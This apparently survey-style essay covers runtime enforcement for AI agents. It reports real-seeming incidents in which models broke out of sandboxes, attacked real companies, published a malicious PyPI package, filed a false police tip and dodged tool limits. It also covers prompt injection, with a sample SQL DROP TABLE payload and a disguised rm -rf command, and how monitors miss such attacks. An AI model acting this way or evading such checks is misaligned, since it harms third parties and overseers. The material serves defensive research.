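An edit automaton cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Suppose a program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one. It eventually closes each resource, but once it has opened the first one, there is never a moment when all of them are closed. An edit automaton that held the program's actions until such a moment would hold them forever.

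The method also requires the monitor to simulate an action before deciding whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. This is a serious restriction for agents, which normally choose each action after reading the result of the last one. If the harness suppresses a web search, it has no real result to give the model.

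In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) builds this requirement into the theory by making every action return a result. Monitors in that model can still enforce all safety policies and some liveness policies.

Ray's analysis is stricter for irreversible tool calls. A gate that has to decide before each call can enforce only safety policies, even if it can replace one action with another. Ray's examples include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, both of which the gate can enforce by keeping a record of past actions. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information. The proof assumes that such decisions are correct, so it doesn't guarantee that a gate relying on this judge will enforce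 the rule.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

Early models assumed that a monitor could stop any event. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish events that a monitor can stop from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. A monitor can enforce this. It cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can block logins until enough time has passed.
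- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time. A monitor cannot enforce this, although it is a safety property. The violation happens when the clock passes the deadline, and the monitor cannot stop the clock.

In general, a policy is enforceable in this model only if every violation can be traced to an event that the monitor can stop. An algorithm must also be able to determine whether a run so far can continue without a violation, and a run in which nothing has happened must comply. If the policy is written as a finite-state machine, a program can determine in advance whether the policy is enforceable.

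Later work made finer distinctions. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) arranges actions by how much control the monitor has over them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European Union's data protection law, records whether a monitor can observe, suppress or cause each event. A monitor that could make a delivery itself could meet the deadline in the second policy.

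Whether an agent's action can be stopped depends on where the policy is enforced. After the harness sent the PocketOS deletion request, it could only observe the reply, but Railway's API could still have refused the request.

The distinction also affects how an operator should word a rule. A check on the agent's tool calls can enforce "the agent deletes nothing unless the backup is less than a day old" if it can look up the backup's age, because it can block the deletion. It cannot enforce "the backup is never more than a day old", because the backup ages even when the agent does nothing.

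### Proving properties of the policy itself

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that static verification of agents assumes a finite workflow fixed in advance. An agent's plans do not meet that condition, but the policy that a runtime check enforces can be written in full before the run starts. A developer can therefore prove properties of the policy without predicting what the agent will do.

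*Tether* (2026) describes a system in which the developer specifies a policy, a starting state and a bad state. A language model then tries either to prove that no sequence of actions allowed by the policy leads to the bad state, or to find a sequence that does. The policy in the experiments had 24 rules plus many exceptions, so a person could easily overlook a gap. A successful proof holds regardless of what the agent's model writes, as long as every relevant action goes through the policy check and the check keeps an accurate record of the state.

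Undecidability can return if the policy language is too powerful. Ray proves that if policies can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it ever blocks anything. A more restricted language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, avoids this problem and can still express spending caps and a ban on sending messages after the user revokes access.

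## What people learn from an agent's logs, and how late they learn it

A runtime check can only enforce a policy that somebody has thought to write. People often learn which events to forbid by studying transcripts of runs that went wrong. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own transcripts for such runs and found several serious incidents, one of them about seven months old. It published detailed accounts of its findings.

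### From a transcript to a repair

Log study involves six steps, and each of them can lose information or add delay:

1. Recording. The harness saves the transcript, which includes a remote system's replies but not the later consequences for the people who use that system.
2. Selecting. Analysts choose which transcripts to examine, because there are usually too many to read. Harmful runs outside the selection remain unknown.
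3. Reading. People or language models go through the transcripts. A single run may contain thousands of actions.
4. Labelling. The readers mark runs or actions as harmful or harmless, and they can be wrong in either direction.
5. Diagnosing. Analysts try to work out what caused the harmful action, sometimes with experiments.
6. Fixing. Somebody changes the agent's tools, permissions, instructions, runtime checks or model. Until then, the same thing can happen again.

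Human labels are sometimes worse than automated ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments used to train the company's models, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faults stayed in training for longer.

An organisation that reads an agent's logs after a run has ended cannot prevent the first harmful action, however quickly it completes the six steps. If a failure happens twice a week and the six steps take 12 weeks, about 24 failures will occur before the repair.

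Analysts can sometimes find a weakness before it causes harm. In August 2026, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several faults in its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to confine the models. The models had used these faults but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

One customer's loss can also help protect others if the provider fixes the problem in time. But Railway added a delay to API deletions only after both PocketOS and an earlier customer had lost volumes.

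### Anthropic's transcript reviews

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. In six of the runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest of these six runs dated from April.

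In all six runs, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, knew about it. The three incidents were:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
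- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

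Anthropic sent notice to the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them. Neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems acted much faster, removing the malicious package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it.

The July review was incomplete. In September, Anthropic explained that the AI agent it had used to search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was the oldest of the four and the last that Anthropic found.

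In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, took credentials and changed settings to make access easier.

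Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, or roughly one in every 1.3 million transcripts checked in the second stage. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, people would have to sort through about 9,200 false alarms. The first stage would discard any harmful run that showed none of the signs it screened for.

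The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that hardly any other developer could search on this scale. It also points out that legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, begin only when a company knows about an incident. Victims therefore also find out later when the search is slow.

### What a random sample would have found

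Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Reviewing only a sample is likely to miss incidents this rare.

Suppose an analyst had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random. Each harmful run would have had a chance of 1,000/141,006, or 0.7%, of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contained at least one of the six would have been about

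1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4.2%.

The analyst would have had to read about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance, and about 55,400 for a 95% chance. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 15,400 would take one person more than 2,500 hours, or over a year of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model.

Finding one harmful run would not have revealed the others. A sample of 15,400 runs had a 37% chance of including at least one of the four that attacked the same company, and an 11% chance of including the one that published the malicious package. The analyst would have had to read about 100,000 runs to have an even chance of coming across all three incidents.

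The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every harmful run. If the analyst recognises only half of them, the chance of finding any in 1,000 transcripts falls to about 2%.

Random samples work much better for common failures. If an agent oversteps its instructions in 1% of runs, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten examples, enough to show the problem and roughly estimate its frequency. A random sample can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to search for, whereas Anthropic's two-stage scan depended on people knowing to look for internet access.

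However, sampling can find a run only if the collection includes it. The January run was apparently not among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, so someone who read all of them would still have missed it.

### The false police tip

The September scan had found no further incidents as serious as the first four, but on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious incident. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool.

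Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to report it. The police called the delay in discovering and reporting it "unacceptable".

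Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the part of Anthropic's report about Claude's instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Software that strictly enforced these rules might well have allowed the tip, because a few sentences in a contact form are not obviously destructive.

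Now that the case is known, it is easy to guard against with a rule that holds every form submission until a person approves it. That rule would also hold many harmless actions, because a website's search box is usually a form too. A narrower rule could cover only forms addressed to the police or other authorities, but somebody would have to keep a list of those authorities, and the next mistake might involve a recipient not on it, such as a hospital.

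Anthropic took the blunter measure of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Without that access, the agent cannot submit any form on a real website.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once analysts have found a harmful run, they still have to work out where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this, using failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. Across the three automated methods tested, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

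The models in that test included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 figure of 14.2% probably understates what current ones can do. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, cites at least ten later works on the problem, including new benchmarks and methods that turn the flat log into a graph of causes.

An agent's error may come long before the damage. In the transcript of the PyPI attack, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and had decided to publish a malicious package by action 69. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next action it had concluded that this was probably a simulation. It published the package at around action 1,400.

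A reader could reasonably call any of these steps decisive, or blame the misconfiguration that existed before the run began. The choice affects the repair, because someone who blames the open connection will close it, while someone who blames the decision to publish may add a rule against uploading packages.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the incidents within six weeks. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as intended. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said. It now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and their recklessness,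 in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

One reason for the change was a comparison between the original run and fresh copies of Mythos 5. When the copies saw each tool result on its own, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but usually failed to do so during the task.

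Anthropic also used resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, edit what the model has just read, and let it continue many times. If the edit changes how often the model takes the harmful action, the edited information probably matters to its choice.

Adding evidence at action 67 that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

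The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real. It interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of unmodified continuations. A record showing that the company was years old hardly changed this rate, but a notice prohibiting access reduced it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator to zero. Information about permission affected this model's behaviour much more than information about whether the target was real.

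Resampling is better evidence of cause than the model's own explanation, but it has limits. The edited transcript still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may encourage the model to continue, and the researchers usually sampled only a few further steps. Language models also did most of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

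### Replaying monitors on the recorded runs

A recorded incident can also serve as a test for a monitor that did not exist when the incident happened. Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents from its July report:

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
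| Claude Code's action classifier | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught |

Anthropic built the live blocking monitor in response to the incidents. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor catches these behaviours reliably. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, because a monitor should do well on the incidents it was designed to catch.

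The classifiers for cyber misuse would also have stopped all three attacks, but they would have stopped the exercises as well. They are meant to prevent users from hacking other people with Claude, and they flagged the exercise instructions before the model had done anything. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from 1%.

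Removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor caught the research model's attack largely because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the attack, perhaps because the tool calls and results alone did not make the harm clear. An operator could run the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

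A replay cannot fully predict what an agent would do after being blocked, because the recorded run continues as if nothing had been blocked. To explore this, Anthropic resampled a small number of continuations using the blocks from Claude Code's classifier. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, but Anthropic did not test enough cases to say how often it would eventually get through.

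The transcripts also suggest how long a monitor has to act. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and publishing the package. Opus 4.7 started downloading users' email addresses only about 25 actions after it discovered the real company. A monitor that checked the run every hundred actions could have prevented the publication but would probably have been too late to prevent the download.

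### What logs supply to runtime checks

Runtime checks catch failures sooner than log analysis does, but people need to know what to check for. Reading transcripts can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to prohibit. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company undid three days of training and changed the environments that had taught the model this habit.

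The January incident is another example. A designer might have foreseen that an agent would attack the wrong machine, but would have been less likely to foresee that it would first try and fail to quit. A working abort command might have prevented the attack without any new rule about which machines the agent could reach.

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked its outside testers to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed and the exercise has a solution. An agent with an impossible task often looks for a way round it. Prompts should state which targets and actions the agent is allowed, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false. During the run, a monitor given these limits should end the exercise if the agent violates them.

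Experiments on transcripts can also help a developer decide when to intervene. Anthropic used transcripts in which Mythos 5 had taken a harmful action, inserted a reminder of the task's limits at different points before that action, and had the model continue from there. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A harness could therefore repeat the limits just before each risky step. It would still need a check that can block the call, because the model carried on in 10% of continuations even with the best-timed reminder.

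Logs also supply the labelled cases needed to measure a check's error rates. Harmless cases are plentiful, so an operator can estimate a proposed rule's false positive rate by running it over thousands of ordinary transcripts before deploying it. Many of the actions the rule would have blocked will be ones its designer never considered, such as a routine search that uses a form.

Dangerous cases are much scarcer. A monitor that catches three independent incidents out of three could still have a false negative rate as high as 63%, because a monitor that bad would catch all three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 10%, a monitor would have to catch 29 incidents out of 29. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents. The thousands of actions within those runs don't count as independent tests, because actions in the same run are too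 similar.

Developers can turn an incident into a simulation to produce more cases. Anthropic built a version of the capture-the-flag exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic now includes this scenario in its standard pre-release tests.

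Simulated cases are plentiful and cause no harm, but they may differ from real ones in important ways. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network, and a monitor tuned on these runs might rely on features of the simulation that a real attack would lack.

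## Blocking tool calls with written rules

Once people know which actions they want to prevent, they can write rules that a program applies to every tool call. The program compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules and usually decides within milliseconds whether to allow the call, without consulting a person or a language model. It always makes the same decision for the same call with the same history, so a developer can test a rule before relying on it.

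### One call from capture to reply

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an interceptor and an attack that it should stop. An agent has to summarise customer feedback, but an attacker has hidden instructions in that feedback. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model follows the instructions and requests this tool call:

```
execute_sql("SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --")
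```

The first command reads the table of users, and the second deletes the audit log. Aegis handles the call as follows:

1. **Capture.** Aegis modifies the software library through which the harness communicates with the model. When a reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate checking program.
2. **Parsing.** The checking program separates the tool's name, `execute_sql`, from its arguments. It extracts all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats anything nested more deeply as suspicious.
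3. **Matching.** It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, then with the operator's own policies. One of the patterns covers several database commands joined in a single query, as here.
4. **Decision.** Aegis can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. Some other interceptors can also change the call, by running an action that the developer chose in advance.
5. **Logging.** Aegis signs a record of the call and the decision. Each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later tampering.
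6. **Reply.** The model learns that the call did not run. In a demonstration of Aegis, the agent then told the user that the request had been rejected.

The wording of the reply to a blocked call matters because the agent usually keeps working. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an interceptor that returns the reason for the block and a request to try other tools or arguments. The agent can then finish a legitimate task after one forbidden call, but it may also look for another way to get the forbidden result, and the rules have to cover that too.

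### A complete rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, define a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it; a list of predicates, which are true-or-false tests; and an enforcement, which is what happens if every test is true. The following rule applies to an agent that writes and runs Python code:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger
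    PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The `PythonREPL` tool runs the code, and `user_inspection` pauses the agent until the user agrees or refuses. The rule could instead stop the run, carry out a predefined action or prompt the model to reconsider.

The developer has to write the predicate `is_destructive_cmd` in ordinary code. A crude version might look for `rm`, the Linux command for deleting files, followed by a space:

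```python
def is_destructive_cmd(code):
    return "rm " in code
```

Suppose the agent proposes `os.system("ls reports")`, which lists the files in a folder. The predicate is false, so the code runs. If the agent proposes `os.system("rm -r reports")`, which deletes the folder, the predicate is true and the user has to decide whether to run it.

This predicate makes both kinds of error. `shutil.rmtree("reports")` deletes the same folder, but the rule lets it through because it has no space after `rm`. `print("Please confirm order")` deletes nothing, but the rule blocks it because "confirm" ends in "rm" and is followed by a space. A predicate that analysed the structure of the code would avoid the second error, but its author would still have to list the many ways Python can delete a file.

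### Tests with code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules in three domains:

| Domain | Without rules | With rules | Average time to evaluate predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Python programs | Agent tried to run 422 | 333 flagged (79%) | 2.83 ms |
| Hazardous robot tasks | 0–79% carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% carried out | 1.11 ms |
| Driving scenarios with accidents or violations | Eight scenarios | All eight handled correctly | Not reported |

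The paper reports a prevention rate of over 90% for code. Its results support that figure only without two categories in which the agent ran code but left out the requested fault. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the programs they missed could leak secrets through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let those run. The test used only risky requests, so it cannot show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

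In the robot tests, one rule let the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. This rule alone prevented 96 hazardous cases. The tests also included safe tasks, and the share that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a fairly small drop.

The rules and scenarios in the driving tests both came from an earlier project. The perfect score shows that AgentSpec can express those rules, but it is weak evidence about situations the earlier project did not cover.

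Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write some. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring that banned all pouring, including watering plants. One of o1's driving rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

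The delay AgentSpec adds is negligible compared with the agents' average running times of 25.4 seconds for code and 9.8 seconds for robots. However, if a rule requires a person's input, the delay includes the time that person takes to respond.

### Permissions for a single task

Progent blocks every tool call that no rule allows, whereas the deletion rule above stops only certain actions. Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule can also forbid a call, and a forbidding rule overrides any rule in the same policy that allows the call.

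A general list of allowed calls would have to be very long, so Progent uses a language model to write a list, or policy, for each task. In an example by Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. To carry out the to-do list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so Progent expands the policy to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. It later narrows the policy so that messages can go only to the user's own account. When a planted instruction makes the agent try to forward the inbox to an outsider, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows `send_email`.

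The model that updates the policy reads the same emails, so an attacker could trick it into allowing `send_email`. Progent therefore uses a solver to check whether each proposed policy allows any call that the old one did not. It applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for wider ones. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues measured how often attacks made an agent carry out the planted task. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results are for a setting that approved every wider policy automatically. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed in place throughout the task, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Most of the remaining failures on ASB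 involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

Progent did less well in a test by other researchers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that, in simulated customer-service tasks, a call that broke the service's rules took effect in 2.0% of runs without protection and 2.6% of runs with Progent, a small difference. Of the 41 forbidden calls that got past Progent, 36 broke rules about the order of events or the state of the system, which cannot be expressed as conditions on the arguments of a single call. One example is changing a phone line before identifying the customer.

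### Disguised commands and small test suites

Written rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written in another form. The line `r=rm; $r -rf /` tries to delete every file on a computer but does not contain the text `rm -rf`. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an interceptor that undoes nine common disguises before applying 170 rules. The interceptor rewrites the text without running it, for example by replacing `$r` with `rm`. It then checks both the original and the rewritten versions and acts on the most severe result.

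Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 actions and found a false negative rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. Without the rewriting step, the false negative rate rose to 15.7%. A list of 50 forbidden patterns raised no false alarms but missed 85.2% of the dangerous actions. Adding a language model as a second judge reduced AgentTrust's false negative rate to 0.3% but raised its false positive rate to 4.8%.

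These figures probably overstate AgentTrust's performance, because Yang added rules to fill gaps that the test actions exposed and then kept those actions in the test. Some errors on a separate set of 300 actions would be hard to fix by adding patterns. AgentTrust could not recognise a software package with a misspelt name as malicious without a list of genuine packages. It also allowed an upload command that could be harmless or disastrous, depending on the data another program fed into it.

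AgentTrust has four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A warning still lets the action run, so Yang counts a warning about a dangerous action as a miss. For many risky commands, AgentTrust also suggests a safer one. For example, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer modify a website's folder, AgentTrust suggests settings that let only the owner modify it.

Aegis had better results on a smaller test. It blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' own suite, wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six false alarms were ordinary database queries whose `OR` conditions resembled a common attack.

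The 48 attacks are weak evidence of how Aegis would perform in use. Yuan and colleagues took them from documented techniques, and most belong to the same categories as the patterns that Aegis searches for. Even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, a check that missed 6% of attacks would have had about a 5% chance of catching all 48. Real attackers also do not choose attacks at random, since they can keep trying until one gets through.

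An operator can also learn little from the suite about overeager actions. None of the database patterns the paper lists describes a plain `DELETE FROM customers`. This command uses no attack technique but would be disastrous if the agent sent it by mistake. An operator would have to write a separate policy for it.

### Harm spread over ordinary calls

An agent may read a file of passwords, convert data to another text format and send a web request, each for a good reason. If it does all three in succession with the same data, it may be stealing the passwords. Blocking any one of these actions would prevent a lot of useful work, and a rule that checks each call separately cannot detect the sequence.

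*STAC* (2025) is a benchmark of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless tool calls leads to harm. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time. AgentTrust includes a component that looks for seven dangerous sequences, but turning it off did not change Yang's test results, because the tests presented each action on its own.

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule by skipping a required call. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software for self-driving cars. An agent estimates how a car's camera is moving, then uses the estimate to identify moving objects. The policy requires it to validate the estimate first, but it skips that step. Every call it makes is valid, and the final output passes a format check, but the agent may have mistaken a pedestrian for part of the background.

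VIGIL checks each proposed call against the history of the run. On 152 labelled runs, it had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. Its F1 score was 15.8 percentage points higher than the best alternative tested. VIGIL depends on a complete record of tool calls, so it cannot detect a step that happens inside a script.

### A rule with memory

A rule can depend on past events by keeping a small record of them. One way to keep this record is with a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state after certain events.

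*Tether* gives an example in which a company wants to keep its inventory, `servers.csv`, off an outside website. The agent may read the inventory and may upload a status report to that website. The danger is that it will copy the inventory into the report first. This machine prevents that:

| Current state | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is public | Upload the report | Allow | Report is public |
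| Report is public | Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Report is sensitive |
| Report is sensitive | Upload the report | Block | Report is sensitive |
| Report is sensitive | Copy a public file over the report | Allow | Report is public |

The upload command is identical in the first and third rows, so a rule that checks only the command could not allow one and block the other. The machine should change state only after an action succeeds, as *Trident* (2026) specifies for its own policies. Otherwise, a failed attempt to copy the inventory would make a harmless report count as sensitive.

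This machine follows a single file, so an agent could evade it by copying the inventory to a temporary file and uploading that. Tether avoids this by labeling every file and passing the label on to each copy. One rule against uploading sensitive files then covers all the copies.

If the agent reads the inventory itself, Tether marks all of the agent's later text as sensitive, because the system cannot trace which parts came from the inventory. This is cautious, but it can block the upload of a harmless note.

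### Rules replayed on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well rules that take earlier events into account work on existing records of agent runs. They wrote five rules in a formal language for events over time and checked the records against them with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. The rules required approval before an agent destroyed something, disabled a protection, made a payment, sent data out, or changed a setting or device.

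The rules flagged the harmful final step in 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks. In each of these flagged attacks, the first alarm came no later than the final harmful call, so a live check could have blocked that call. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), which is far too many for automatic blocking. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because users often want the agent to pay someone.

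The false alarms occurred mainly because the records contained almost no approvals. The AgentDojo runs had none, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve a particular action. A rule against payments without approval therefore flagged every payment, and a simple list of forbidden words would have worked just as well. Approvals are common in some other settings. In 52.5% of the 1,980 customer-service runs in the benchmark τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

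#### Where the account number came from

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule that made better use of the history by flagging a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. They describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack the account number appears only in an email.

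The new rule raised 6 false alarms in 25 harmless banking runs, while a rule that flagged every payment raised 11. It also flagged fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%. In a larger comparison of 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms.

However, the rule treated anything formatted like account data as genuine. The researchers added one line to the text the agent had read, listing the attacker's account in the usual format. The rule then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases.

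The repaired rule accepted an account number only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had requested. The planted line then had no effect, and the rule still caught the same attacks with the same number of false alarms. An attacker might still get their account number into the genuine records by sending the user a small payment, because the rule accepts past senders as well as past recipients.

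These rules need a reliable record of where each piece of data came from. If the log contains an account number but not its source, the monitor cannot tell whether the number came from the bank's records or an attacker's email. AgentDojo and STAC also lack real timestamps, so researchers cannot use them to test a rule that approval expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording 12 fields for every event, including its time, the source of the data, any approval and the state of the system before and after. The harness already has this information when it runs a tool, so recording it would add little overhead.

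Like any replay of finished runs, the study cannot show what the agents would have tried after a block.

### Where written rules break

Rules fail when an agent does something their author did not foresee. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that AgentSpec rules written for one group of AgentDojo tasks caught almost nothing when tested on other groups. For example, a rule about posting messages to Slack did not apply to a tool for sending email. Blocking every action that no rule allows would stop the unfamiliar tool, but it would also stop harmless actions the author had overlooked. AgentTrust normally allows an action that matches no rule, although the operator can have it ask for a review instead.

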